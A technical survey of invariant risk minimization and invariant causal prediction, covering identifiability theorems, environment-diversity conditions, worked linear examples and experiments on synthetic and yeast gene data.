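The first synthetic experiment has three causes of Y and three effects. The covariances of the inputs and the coefficients in the effects' equations vary between environments, and each environment has 4,000 examples. Over 100 repetitions, the search had a lower test error than pooling for any number of training environments. With more than four environments it recovered an invariant set, and with more than five it predicted as well as a regression on the true causes. With unlimited data, two environments that differ in so many ways would almost always be enough to identify the effects. The extra environments probably helped for statistical reasons, since each one adds another chance to detect a difference. In a problem with 15 causes and 15 effects, which was too large for a full search, the greedy version did better than the other methods.

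In another synthetic experiment, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues intervened on none, one, two or three of the non-causal inputs during training and recorded which inputs the search selected. Without interventions, it always selected every input. When they intervened on some non-causal inputs, the search excluded those inputs in many repetitions and usually kept the others. Based on this result, they remark that the search can exclude only inputs that shift in training.

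The relation between Y and the inputs has to change, for example because somebody intervened on X₂'s equation. A shift in an input's distribution is not enough. If only the variance of X₁ differs, the variance of X₂ also changes, because X₂ is downstream of X₁. But {X₁, X₂} is still invariant and predicts better than {X₁}, so the search would choose it.

The main test on real data used measurements by Kemmeren and colleagues of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. The data include 160 observations of unmodified yeast and 1,479 of yeast with one known gene deleted. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues treated the unmodified yeast as one environment and all the deletions together as a second. They used the Lasso to choose ten genes as candidate inputs for predicting the activity of a target gene. For each test, they held out the observation in which one of these ten genes was deleted, trained on the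 rest, and predicted the target gene's activity in the held-out observation.

In 39 of these problems, the deleted gene was a cause of the target by Peters and colleagues' definition. The gene should then remain a good predictor, and pooled regression did well. In another 269 problems, the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but did not cause it. Pooled regression did poorly on these, while predicting the target's average did comparatively well. The subset search predicted reasonably well in both groups, performing comparably to a regression given the correct choice of whether to use the deleted gene. It also made fewer severe errors than pooling in the non-causal group.

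The training data never included the deletion used for testing, so when the search rejected a non-causal gene, it did so using deletions of other genes. This is encouraging, but each test consists of a single observation, the causal group is small, and the comparison of prediction errors does not show how often the selected genes were true causes.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also tried the School dataset, a standard benchmark for learning from several related tasks, and did neither better nor worse than pooling. They suggest that the dataset's environments may not differ enough. This fits Proposition 2, in which the invariant predictor has an advantage only if the environments are spread out.

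They also consider the case where the learner has a few labelled examples from the test environment. Inputs outside the invariant set are then useful again, because the learner can estimate their relation to Y in that environment. The proposed method, for which they offer no guarantee, treats these inputs as missing in the training environments and fits a single Gaussian model to all the data. It did well in simulations, but its error was not significantly different from that of an existing method for learning shared features.

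### Does robustness to all interventions require a causal model?

Theorem 1 assumes an invariant set and derives robustness. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) goes in the other direction, proving that an agent must have learned a causal model if it adapts well to a large enough set of interventions.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes some variables and makes a decision, with a utility that depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. Prediction is a special case, with the prediction as the decision and the negative loss as the utility. They assume that the decision does not affect the environment and that the best policy depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. Each intervention is "local", meaning that it changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as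 setting it to a constant, adding 3 to it or swapping 0 and 1. They also assume that the agent has an optimal policy for *every* mixture of such interventions on *all* the environment's variables, where a mixture applies each intervention with some probability. They prove that these policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the utility, except in finely tuned cases with probability zero.

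The proof works by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision switches. Suppose an agent has to guess a binary Y without seeing any inputs and scores 1 if it is right. An intervention sets Y to 0 with probability q, and otherwise sets another variable, X, to 1. The probability that Y = 1 is then (1 − q) · P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), and the best guess switches from 1 to 0 when this product falls to one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) must be 0.8. The same procedure with do(X = 0) gives a second probability, and if the two differ, X is a cause of Y. An observer can therefore work out causal effects from the agent's decisions alone.

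If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, its policies still determine an approximate causal model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Some weak causal links may then be impossible to detect. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to compute good policies for all these interventions.

This theorem does not show that IRM recovers causal features. It includes interventions on Y, which the usual invariance assumptions exclude, and a predictor such as Ŷ = X₁ does badly when an intervention sets Y directly. The agent also knows which intervention has occurred and can use a different policy for each, whereas IRM produces one predictor for all environments. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of interventions would still require some causal knowledge, but they do not prove it.

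The theorem implies that if an algorithm produces near-optimal policies for all these interventions, its data and assumptions must be enough to determine the causal model, because its policies depend on nothing else. Richens and Everitt give the example of a label Y that causes a feature X. Unlimited data from one environment reveal the joint distribution of X and Y, but in general this distribution is equally compatible with X causing Y. Unless further assumptions or data determine the causal direction, no algorithm can be robust to every intervention on the two variables. In principle, unlabelled examples of X from the test environments can determine it, since an intervention on Y changes the distribution of X only if Y causes X. Having enough data and assumptions to identify the causal model is therefore a different condition from having a training environment for every intervention.

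Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to agents whose decisions affect the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved such an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

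## Which interventions leave the causal parents as the only invariant set?

An invariant set can be wrong by omitting a causal parent of Y or by including an effect of Y. Changes upstream of Y reveal a missing parent, and changes to the equations of Y's direct effects reveal an included effect. No intervention rules out a set that adds an irrelevant variable to the parents, but that variable gets a weight of zero, so the predictor is the same.

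### ICP and its guarantee

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) tests, for each subset of the inputs, whether the regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and residual distribution in all environments. It returns the intersection of the subsets that pass. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) describes this as using differences between datasets to mimic an intervention that nobody has performed.

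Suppose each test wrongly rejects an invariant set with probability at most α. ICP then accepts the set of causal parents with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it does, the intersection of the accepted sets contains only causal parents. Peters and colleagues conclude that ICP returns no false causes with probability at least 1 − α. Because the argument relies only on the test of the parent set, ICP needs no correction for the number of subsets it tests. The guarantee holds for any collection of environments, however similar, and their diversity affects only how many of the causes ICP finds.

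### The identifiability theorem

Theorem 2 of Peters and colleagues gives conditions under which ICP finds all of them. It assumes a linear structural causal model with Gaussian noise, no loops and no hidden variables. One environment is purely observational. The others come from interventions on the inputs, and Y's equation and noise never change. With unlimited data, ICP returns exactly the causal parents if any one of these conditions holds:

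- For every input, some environment fixes that input alone at a value other than its observational mean.
- For every input, some environment changes the noise of that input alone. It either multiplies the noise by a factor A, where the average of A² is finite and not 1, or adds a term whose mean is nonzero or whose variance is nonzero and finite.
- A single second environment changes the noise of all the inputs at once. Each input's noise gets its own random factor or its own random shift, drawn independently from a continuous distribution (for factors, with a finite average of A²). The coefficients in the inputs' equations may change as well.

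The third condition suits data pooled from many imprecise experiments, such as gene knock-outs that also disturb other genes. With thirty inputs, the first two conditions can be met with 31 environments and the third with two. None of the conditions requires observing anywhere near every do(X = x). One new value per input is enough because the model is linear.

The proof for the first condition is short:

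1. Suppose ICP accepts a set whose regression coefficients differ from the causal ones.
2. The residual is then Y's own noise plus a weighted sum of inputs, where the weights are the errors in the coefficients.
3. Among the inputs with nonzero weight, pick one that is not upstream of any other.
4. The environment that fixes this input alone changes its mean and leaves the means of the other terms as they were.
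5. The mean of the residual therefore changes, which contradicts the acceptance of the set.

This argument applies to sets that include effects of Y as well as sets that omit parents. So under the first condition, every accepted set yields the causal coefficients, which is a stronger result than the theorem. The same argument works for single noise interventions if we replace the mean of the residual with its variance or its whole distribution.

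Peters and colleagues give an example where the requirement on the fixed value matters. Let Y ← A + B + noise and B ← −A + noise, where A and the noise in B have the same distribution with mean zero. A cancels out of Y, so setting A to 0 leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. Setting B to 0 also leaves it unchanged, because A has the same distribution as the noise in B. The empty set is therefore invariant and ICP returns nothing, even though each input has had its own intervention. Setting B to 1 instead would shift the mean of Y and show that Y depends on at least one input. Such exact cancellations are rare, and Peters and colleagues expect that much weaker interventions will usually be enough.

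Theorem 3 of "Causal inference by using invariant prediction" shows that one intervention can be enough for invariant causal prediction (ICP) to return all the parents of Y. The intervention must be on a parent that every other parent directly causes and that is not itself a cause, direct or indirect, of any other parent. If the model's coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, ICP then returns all the parents with probability one, even if the experimenter doesn't know which variable was intervened on. Suppose that A causes B, that both cause Y, and that B is noisier in the second environment. ICP rejects A alone because regressing Y on A leaves a larger residual in that environment. It rejects B alone because B is now less strongly correlated with A, which changes the coefficient when Y is regressed on B.

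### An effect that nobody intervenes on

Theorem 3 promises that the *intersection* of the accepted sets is right. It does not promise that the accepted set with the lowest error is right, and this is the set that an IRM-like method would choose. The earlier example in which only the variance of X₁ changes shows the difference. With the other noise variances set to 1, it becomes:

> X₁ ← N(0, s)
>
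> Y ← X₁ + N(0, 1)
>
> X₂ ← Y + N(0, 1)

X₁ is the sole parent of Y, so any two values of s satisfy Theorem 3. ICP rejects the empty set because the variance of Y is s + 1, and it rejects {X₂} because the coefficient (s + 1)/(s + 2) depends on s. It accepts {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} and correctly returns X₁.

But X₁ and X₂ each differ from Y by independent noise of variance 1, so the best prediction from both is their average, (X₁ + X₂)/2. Its error is 1/2 in every environment, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. Since neither the weights nor the error depend on s, training on a thousand values of s is no better than training on two. The average is optimal even under do(X₁ = x) for every x. IRM therefore selects it over the causal predictor.

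If an intervention then sets X₂ to c, this predictor's error is 1 + s/4 + c²/4. With s = 4 and c = 10, the error is 27, while the causal predictor's error is still 1.

### Reading the invariant sets off a graph

To find the invariant sets without calculating regressions, one can add the environment to the causal graph as a variable E, as Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, do. E has an arrow to every input whose equation or noise differs between environments, and no arrow to Y. A set S is invariant if it blocks every path from E to Y, where a path may follow arrows in either direction. There are two ways for S to block a path:

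- The path passes through a member of S at which two arrowheads do not meet.
- Two arrowheads meet at some variable on the path, and S contains neither that variable nor anything downstream of it.

The second rule is less obvious. Suppose both the environment and Y influence X₂. The environment alone carries no information about Y, but it does once X₂ is known, because a high X₂ in an environment that tends to lower X₂ suggests a high Y.

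Strictly, blocking every path guarantees invariance, but a set may also be invariant through an exact cancellation like the one between A and B. Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, conjecture that such exceptions have probability zero when the model's parameters come from a continuous distribution. They also derive three rules from the graph:

- If the environments directly change a parent of Y, every invariant set contains that parent. Nothing else can block the path E → parent → Y.
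- If they directly change a child of Y (a direct effect), no invariant set contains the child or anything downstream of it, because including either would open the path E → child ← Y.
- If they change nothing upstream of Y, the empty set is invariant and ICP returns nothing.

In the model above, the only arrow from E goes to X₁. Including X₁ blocks that path, so an invariant set can also contain X₂. Intervening on another parent of X₂ does not rule X₂ out either. Let X₃ ← N(0, t) be a second parent of X₂, so that X₂ ← Y + X₃ + N(0, 1), and let only t vary. The path is now E → X₃ → X₂ ← Y. The set {X₁, X₂} opens it, and the regression weight on X₂ is 1/(t + 2), which changes with t. But {X₁, X₂, X₃} blocks the path at X₃. The best predictor from all three inputs is (X₁ + X₂ − X₃)/2, with an error of 1/2 for every t, because subtracting X₃ removes the disturbance that the intervention introduced.

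The table lists the invariant sets for different choices of what varies.

| Inputs that change | Invariant sets | ICP returns | Invariant set with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All eight | Nothing | {X₁, X₂, X₃} |
| X₁ | {X₁}, {X₁, X₂}, {X₁, X₃}, {X₁, X₂, X₃} | X₁ | {X₁, X₂, X₃} |
| X₃ | All except {X₂} and {X₁, X₂} | Nothing | {X₁, X₂, X₃} |
| X₁ and X₃ | {X₁}, {X₁, X₃}, {X₁, X₂, X₃} | X₁ | {X₁, X₂, X₃} |
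| X₂ | ∅, {X₁}, {X₃}, {X₁, X₃} | Nothing | {X₁} |
| X₁ and X₂ | {X₁}, {X₁, X₃} | X₁ | {X₁} |

When X₁ and X₃ both change, every input except X₂ has been the target of an intervention, and the lowest-error set still includes X₂. A change to X₂'s own equation removes it at once. (In the last two rows, {X₁, X₃} ties with {X₁} because X₃ gets a weight of zero.)

The list of accepted sets can hold more information than either method uses. Gamella and Heinze-Deml prove that any variable upstream of Y belongs to at least half of the sets that block all paths. When only X₃ changes, X₂ belongs to two of the six invariant sets, so it cannot be a cause of Y. Both ICP, which takes the intersection of the sets, and a method that keeps only the most accurate set lose this information. When only X₁ changes, X₂ belongs to exactly half of the sets, so the rule does not exclude it as a cause.

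### Too few variables or too many

Mogensen and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, ICP returns exactly those parents of Y that the environments change directly or that directly cause a changed variable upstream of Y. This explains Theorem 3, in which every other parent is a direct cause of the one that changes. It also shows how ICP can return the empty set even when the environments affect Y. In a chain X₀ → X₁ → Y where only X₀ changes, {X₀} and {X₁} are both invariant, so the intersection that ICP returns is empty. Mogensen and colleagues propose returning the union of all invariant sets that contain no smaller invariant set, which in the chain gives X₀ and X₁. This union contains only direct and indirect causes of Y, but with real data that guarantee requires the tests to be good at rejecting sets that are not invariant, which ICP's guarantee does not.

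The relevant set for prediction is the stable blanket, which Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* and Kühne and colleagues later used. It contains the parents of Y, the children of Y that are neither intervened on nor downstream of a child that is, and those children's other parents. Pfister and colleagues prove that it has the lowest squared error among sets that keep the average of Y stable under the interventions considered. Without interventions, the stable blanket is the Markov blanket, the smallest set of inputs that makes all the others uninformative about Y. Intervening on every input reduces it to the parents of Y.

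The lowest-error invariant predictor is therefore the causal one exactly when every child of Y is changed or lies downstream of a changed child. The parents need not change. ICP has the opposite requirement, because its output depends only on changes to variables upstream of Y. The rows for X₁ and X₂ in the table show that a collection of environments can satisfy either requirement without the other. Changing every parent and every child satisfies both, even if the remaining inputs stay the same.

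When the training environments lack diversity, ICP returns a short or empty list of causes, which the user can see. A risk-minimising method such as IRM instead returns a predictor that passes every invariance check and has a lower training error than the causal one, with no equivalent of ICP's empty list to reveal the failure.

Interventions on the same variable can also differ in strength. Pfister and colleagues consider environments that shift X₂ by different amounts, with variance V across environments. Least squares on the pooled data then gives X₁ the weight (1 + V)/(2 + V) and X₂ the weight 1/(2 + V). At V = 8 these are 0.9 and 0.1, so the weight on the spurious feature X₂ shrinks as the shifts grow but never reaches zero. An invariance test with unlimited data excludes X₂ for any V above zero. Methods based on invariance therefore help most when the training interventions act on the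 right variables but are weaker than those in testing.

### The two conditions in nonlinear models

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* extends the distinction beyond linear models. It uses kernels (measures of similarity between data points) to represent the distribution of Y given a set of inputs as an operator between function spaces, and calls the set invariant if the operator is the same in every environment. With suitable kernels, this is the criterion that ICP tests. A linear kernel on Y gives the weaker condition behind IRM, which compares only the average of Y given the inputs.

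The paper splits "sufficient diversity" into two assumptions. Parent activation requires that, for every set of variables that omits a parent of Y, the distribution of Y given that set differs between at least two environments. Descendant activation requires the same for every set that includes an effect of Y. If both assumptions and modularity hold, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the parents of Y and none of its effects. The parents are therefore the unique smallest invariant set.

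Changing every parent does not always ensure parent activation. If Y levels off for large inputs, a big shift in one parent can push Y onto the plateau, where the other parents no longer affect it. A stronger intervention on one parent can therefore make the others harder to detect as causes.

In simulations with eight inputs and three causes, the invariance test accepted 92% to 100% of the sets that added a non-effect to the parents, as the theory predicts. The share of runs in which it accepted the parents and no smaller set rose from 38% with 500 examples to 88% with 2,000. In a harder problem with 1,000 inputs and four causes, choosing the smallest accepted set recovered exactly the right variables in only 38% of runs, even with 2,000 examples. Each of these figures comes from eight runs. A linear version of IRMv1 did worse on the same problem and selected four variables per run, none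 of them causes. The nonlinear relations and the large number of inputs may explain this. Missing diversity does not, since the environments always changed the children of Y.

In the simulations, strong interventions also made invariance harder to test. They moved the environments' inputs so far apart that an example's inputs nearly identified its environment. This left few comparable examples to test on, and one standard test rejected the true set of parents in every run with a linear mechanism, although its nominal error rate was 5%.

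### Other assumptions can replace some of the diversity

Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, model the inputs as well as Y. Each input must be either a cause, with one coefficient shared by all environments, or a spurious variable that may respond to Y differently in each. For linear Gaussian data they give sufficient conditions for the environments to identify the causes:

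- For any omitted causes, their combined contribution to the mean or the variance of Y must differ between two environments.
- For any added spurious inputs, the sum of α²/σ² must differ, where α is the strength of an input's response to Y and σ² is its noise variance.
- For sets that omit some causes and add some spurious inputs, the added inputs must not be able to compensate exactly for the omitted ones in every environment.

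The second condition is stronger than necessary. If X₂ is Y plus noise in one environment and twice that sum in another, α²/σ² is 1 in both. But the best weight on X₂ falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so its inclusion can still be detected.

Their model can also succeed where changes alone do not, because it assumes that the causes are independent of each other. In the example where only s varies, X₁ and X₂ are correlated, so they cannot both be causes, and the variation in s shows that X₁ is the right one. This rules out the untouched child, but many real sets of causes would violate the independence assumption. When some inputs are irrelevant to Y, Zhang and colleagues find that their method narrows the answer to a class of equivalent sets, and they add a second selection step to find the smallest.

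*Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) identifies the entire causal graph from one base environment and two auxiliary ones, however many variables there are. The equations may be nonlinear, but they must be identical in all three environments, with only the noise distributions changing. The noise terms must be independent and recoverable from the observed variables, and there can be no hidden common causes or loops.

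With two variables, a cause X₁ and an effect X₂, the method works as follows:

1. For each auxiliary environment, take the logarithm of the data's density in the base environment minus that in the auxiliary one, and compute its slope with respect to each variable.
2. The slope with respect to X₂ is a product of two factors. One depends on X₂'s equation and is the same for both auxiliary environments. The other depends only on X₂'s noise.
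3. Divide the slope for the first auxiliary environment by the slope for the second. The shared factor cancels, and the ratio depends only on X₂'s noise, so it is independent of X₁.
4. The same ratio for X₁ involves both noise terms and is not independent of X₂. The asymmetry reveals which variable is the effect.

With more variables, the method finds one that causes none of the others, removes it and repeats the search. In simulations with 3,000 examples per environment, the error in the recovered causal order, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.1 for three variables and 0.3 for twenty. Methods designed for a single environment did no better than guessing.

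The theorem does not show that three environments are enough for IRM. It requires every noise term to change, including Y's, so ICP generally accepts no set. Conversely, ICP allows the inputs' equations to change in any way, while Montagna and Locatello hold them fixed. Their method also uses the full density of the inputs in each environment. IRM uses only the prediction error of Y, so it may still rely on a spurious feature even when the data determine the causal graph.

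## How much diversity does the original linear theorem require?

The theorems for invariant causal prediction list interventions that are enough to recover the causal parents. Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues, the main guarantee for linear IRM, does not specify any interventions or assume Gaussian data or even a causal graph. It requires a certain number of environments and a rank condition on their second moments. Together, these requirements are called linear general position, and they are the moment-rank reading of "span".

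### The theorem

Y depends linearly on some causal features Z₁, and the learner observes a linear mixture X of Z₁ and other features Z₂:

> Y = γ · Z₁ + ε
>
> X = S(Z₁, Z₂)

The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁, but it may be correlated with Z₂ in any way, for instance because Z₂ is an effect of Y. The weights γ and the mixing matrix S are the same in all environments, while the distributions of Z₁, Z₂ and ε can change. Some linear map must recover Z₁ from X, so there is a coefficient vector v₀, the causal predictor, with v₀ · X = γ · Z₁. In the running example, S does no mixing and v₀ = (1, 0).

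With d inputs, the representation Φ is a d × d matrix, and its rank r is the number of independent features it keeps. The final predictor w weights those features, so the whole predictor has coefficients v = Φᵀw. The training environments lie in linear general position of degree r if there are more than d − r + d/r of them and if, for every nonzero vector x with d entries,

> dim span { Eₑ[XXᵀ]x − Eₑ[Xε], one vector for each training environment e } > d − r.

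Eₑ is the average in environment e. Theorem 9 then guarantees that if a single w is optimal on top of Φ in every training environment, it is also optimal in every other environment. The requirements for ten inputs are as follows.

| Rank r of Φ | d − r + d/r | Environments needed | Dimension the vectors must span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 14 | at least 9 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | at least 6 |
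| 10 | 1 | 2 | at least 1 |

Representations of higher rank need fewer environments, which Arjovsky and colleagues find encouraging, but the last row applies only to problems without informative spurious features. For the causal predictor to satisfy the constraint, Φ must map the vector Eₑ[Xε] to zero in every environment. If five of the ten features are spurious and these vectors span five dimensions, a causal representation has rank at most 5, so the theorem requires at least eight environments.

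### The proof

The argument compares the dimension of the vectors with the space available to them:

1. Suppose Φ has rank r, w is optimal on top of it in every training environment, and v = Φᵀw differs from v₀.
2. Let qₑ = Eₑ[XXᵀ]v − Eₑ[XY]. This is half the gradient of the squared error with respect to v. Since no change in w lowers the error, Φqₑ = 0.
3. Every qₑ therefore lies in the kernel of Φ (the vectors that Φ sends to zero), which has dimension d − r.
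4. Substituting Y = v₀ · X + ε gives qₑ = Eₑ[XXᵀ](v − v₀) − Eₑ[Xε]. This is the vector in the rank condition, with x = v − v₀.
5. By that condition, the vectors qₑ span more than d − r dimensions, so they cannot all fit in the kernel. Hence v = v₀.

### Two noise levels in the running example

Theorem 4 in the same paper shows that a linear predictor v satisfies the IRM constraint for some Φ if and only if v · ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 in every environment, so the constraint can be tested without choosing Φ. If w is optimal on top of Φ in every environment, each gradient lies in the kernel of Φ, which is orthogonal to v. Conversely, if v is orthogonal to every gradient, a representation that keeps only the feature v · X satisfies the constraint. The product v · ∇Rᵉ(v) is also the slope in the IRMv1 penalty, so for linear predictors a zero penalty is equivalent to the full constraint.

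Now take the predictor Ŷ = aX₁ + bX₂ in the running example, and write s for σ². The averages of X₁², X₁X₂ and X₁Y are all s, that of X₂² is 2s + 1, and that of X₂Y is 2s. The condition becomes

> s(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

The left side is linear in s. If it is zero at both s = 10 and s = 20, the bracket and b² must both be zero. So b = 0, and then a² = a, which leaves a = 0 (the constant 0) or a = 1 (the causal predictor). Minimising the error term selects a = 1. In the plane of coefficients, each environment's condition is an ellipse, and the two ellipses touch only at (0, 0) and (1, 0). Any two different noise levels give the same result.

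The calculation extends to several causes and several effects. If s scales every source of variation except the effects' own noise, the condition is again s times a bracket plus a sum of squares of the (suitably scaled) weights on the effects. If it holds for two values of s, all those weights must be zero. Many combinations of the causes still satisfy the constraint, but the one with the lowest error is the causal predictor.

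For 20 inputs and a representation of rank 10, Theorem 9 requires 13 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues tested problems of this size in simulations with ten causes, ten effects and three training environments. They varied the noise in Y in some set-ups and in the effects in others, and sometimes added hidden common causes or mixed the inputs. In all eight set-ups, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and say that two environments are often enough.

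### The same example violates general position

The causal representation in the running example keeps one of two inputs, so the relevant degree is 1. General position then requires at least four environments, and the vectors qₑ must span the whole plane for every predictor other than the causal one. For the constant predictor 0, qₑ = −Eₑ[XY] = −(s, 2s), which lies on the same line for every s. The condition therefore fails for every choice of noise levels, however many environments there are.

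This failure reflects a real gap in the constraint. The feature 2X₁ − X₂ is uncorrelated with Y at every noise level, so its best weight is 0 in every training environment. In an environment that sets X₂ to 0, the feature becomes 2X₁ and its best weight is ½. A representation can thus satisfy the constraint in training and violate it elsewhere, which Theorem 9 is meant to rule out. IRM still finds the causal predictor because always predicting 0 has a high error, but the theorem concerns only the constraint, not the error. General position is therefore sufficient for recovering the causal predictor, but not necessary.

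The condition also fails at predictors that could never satisfy the constraint. For Ŷ = X₂, the prediction error is X₂'s own noise, which is uncorrelated with X₁, so qₑ = (0, 1) at every noise level and these vectors span only a line. Yet v · qₑ = 1, so Theorem 4 excludes this predictor with a single environment. The proof of Theorem 9 doesn't use the fact that v must be orthogonal to the kernel of Φ, so it needs a stronger assumption than necessary.

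### Almost all matrices satisfy the condition

Under Theorem 10, general position seems easy to satisfy. If the vectors Eₑ[Xε] are fixed and there are more than d − r + d/r environments, the collections of second-moment matrices Eₑ[XXᵀ] that violate it have measure zero. Matrices drawn from a continuous distribution therefore satisfy it with probability one.

The required number of environments comes from counting equations in the proof. The vectors from m environments form the rows of an m × d matrix. For this matrix to have rank d − r, its entries must satisfy r(m − d + r) independent equations. The vector x has d adjustable components. If there are more equations than adjustable components, then in general no x satisfies them all. Rearranging r(m − d + r) > d gives m > d − r + d/r.

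The argument requires every entry of every matrix to vary freely, which the entries cannot do when the environments come from a few interventions on one causal model. A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has three free entries, but in the running example they are s, s and 2s + 1, so the possible matrices form a line. Every collection of environments on that line belongs to the exceptional set, even though matrices with randomly chosen entries would almost never fall in it.

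General position of degree 1 still fails if the noise variances of X₁, Y and X₂ all change independently. The error of Ŷ = X₂ remains uncorrelated with X₁, so the vectors for this predictor still lie on one line. The condition can hold if the strength of the link from Y to X₂ also changes, and four environments with generic variances and link strengths are then enough. "Almost all" therefore refers to a random choice of matrices, which is a poor model of a dataset whose environments differ in one or two mechanisms.

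A violation of general position also does not show whether IRM will fail. When only the variance of X₁ changes between environments, general position fails and IRM relies on X₂, an effect of Y. In the running example, the noise in Y changes as well, and IRM recovers the cause of Y even though general position still fails.

### Nothing fixes the rank

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) object that no result ties the rank of Φ to the IRM objective. Theorem 9 applies to a representation of a given rank, but the objective does not reward high rank. A learner who has eight environments and hopes for rank 5 has no assurance that the lowest-error representation will have that rank. Theorem 4 makes the problem worse, because any predictor that satisfies the constraint can be written with a representation of rank 1, and IRMv1 uses only such representations.

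Arjovsky and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that a high-rank decomposition of the predictor only has to exist, even if training uses rank 1. That is correct, but a spurious predictor may have only low-rank decompositions, and general position of a high degree does not rule those out. To cover every rank, the environments must satisfy the condition for r = 1, which takes 2d environments. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) accordingly restates the theorem informally with more than 2d environments and any nonzero rank.

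Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the theorem requires an extreme number of environments for data such as images, where a few hidden factors generate a very large number of inputs. A representation of those factors has low rank compared with d, so the number of environments required is proportional to d. If the data are linear, one can first drop all directions in which the inputs never vary, which reduces d to the number of factors. This does not work for images, because they lie on curved surfaces.

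### Counting environments without the rank

Theorem 4 suggests that fewer environments are enough. Each environment contributes one equation in the d coefficients of v, and both 0 and v₀ solve all of these equations. At any other v, changing an environment's second moments changes its equation. The reasoning behind Theorem 10 therefore applies here too, so for almost all second moments, d + 1 environments leave only 0 and v₀ as solutions, and the error term selects v₀. For ten inputs, this means 11 environments instead of 20, with no assumption about rank, though the result is still guaranteed only for almost all second moments.

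For two inputs, the count is three. The running example needs only two because its condition is linear in s. The variant from Arjovsky's thesis, in which X₂ ← βY + noise and all noise variances are 1, does need three. Its condition is

> 2b²β² + 2b(a − 1)β + a² − a + b² = 0.

Unless b = 0, this is a quadratic equation in β, so two values of β can both solve it. The predictor −0.796X₁ + 0.060X₂ satisfies it at both β = 10 and β = 20. Its errors there are 1.60 and 0.40, which average exactly 1, the same as for Ŷ = X₁. The linear objective therefore doesn't distinguish the causal predictor from one whose error at β = −200 is about 358, although the thesis states that IRM with two environments yields predictors that work for every β in this example. If the noise in Y has variance 2 instead of 1, the causal predictor is no longer optimal, because two spurious predictors satisfy the constraint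 with an average error of 1.5, compared with 2 for the causal one.

A third value of β rules out these predictors, since a quadratic equation has at most two solutions. General position of degree 1 still fails in the original variant, however many environments there are, because the predictor 2X₁ has qₑ = (1, 0) for every β. Invariant causal prediction needs only two values of β to rule out X₂, because it considers subsets of the inputs rather than weighted combinations of them.

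The diversity condition in Theorem 6.4 of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes the error into account directly. The theorem covers methods that choose the predictor with the lowest error among those whose error is the same in every environment, and it assumes that the causal predictor is one of these. The condition is a system of quadratic equations in the covariances that rules out any other predictor whose error is the same in every environment and no higher than the causal predictor's. In the β example, two environments are again too few, because 0.204X₁ + 0.060X₂ has an error of 0.20 in both, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. Three values of β are also enough here.

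Assumptions about how the environments differ can lower the number further. Rosenfeld and colleagues study a classification model in which the label shifts the mean of every feature, and only the spurious features' means and variances change between environments. For linear representations, they prove that recovering the causal features requires at least one more environment than there are spurious features, and that this many is enough under mild conditions. With five causal and five spurious features, six environments suffice, whereas Theorem 9 requires eight at rank 5. Their result also excludes the zero final predictor, so it avoids the constant predictor that breaks general position in the running example.

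*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives the same number for a linear Gaussian model in which environments differ only in how the label shifts the spurious features. Its rank condition requires the differences between environments to span all the spurious dimensions. Since m environments provide at most m − 1 independent differences, five spurious dimensions require at least six environments. The paper notes that this condition is also sufficient but not necessary, because fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features vary in a more limited way.

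Theorem 9 and these counts assume unlimited data in each environment. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues relax this assumption in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020). They show that if the gradient penalty may be as large as a small number η, the learned predictor is within a distance proportional to √η of the desired one, and the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/η². The number of environments needed still grows in proportion to the number of inputs d for linear models, and as dᵖ if the data come from a polynomial model of degree p.

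The guarantee also depends on using squared error as the loss. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues describe a classification task in which Y equals a binary causal feature exactly, and a binary spurious feature agrees with it most of the time. A linear classifier makes no mistakes in training if its weight on the causal feature is larger than the absolute value of its weight on the spurious one. If the loss is the share of wrong labels, all these classifiers satisfy the IRM constraint with zero error, however many such environments there are. One of them, with weight 1 on the causal feature and 0.5 on the spurious one, fails in an environment where the causal feature is 0 and the spurious feature is 10.

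## What does IRM learn when there are too few environments?

With too few environments, linear IRM returns a predictor that uses spurious features, because such a predictor can satisfy the constraint and still have a lower training error than the causal one. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al.) proves this for the classification model described earlier, in which IRM needs more environments than there are spurious features. Other methods need fewer environments, sometimes only one or two, but they make further assumptions about the data.

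### The threshold

In the model, the label Y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. Given Y, the features in environment e follow

> Z₁ ← Y·m + N(0, τ²)
>
> Z₂ ← Y·μₑ + N(0, σₑ²)

Z₁ and Z₂ can each have many components with independent noise, and the learner observes an invertible linear mixture of them. The values of m and τ are the same in every environment, but μₑ and σₑ vary. Let dₑ be the number of components of Z₂, and E the number of training environments.

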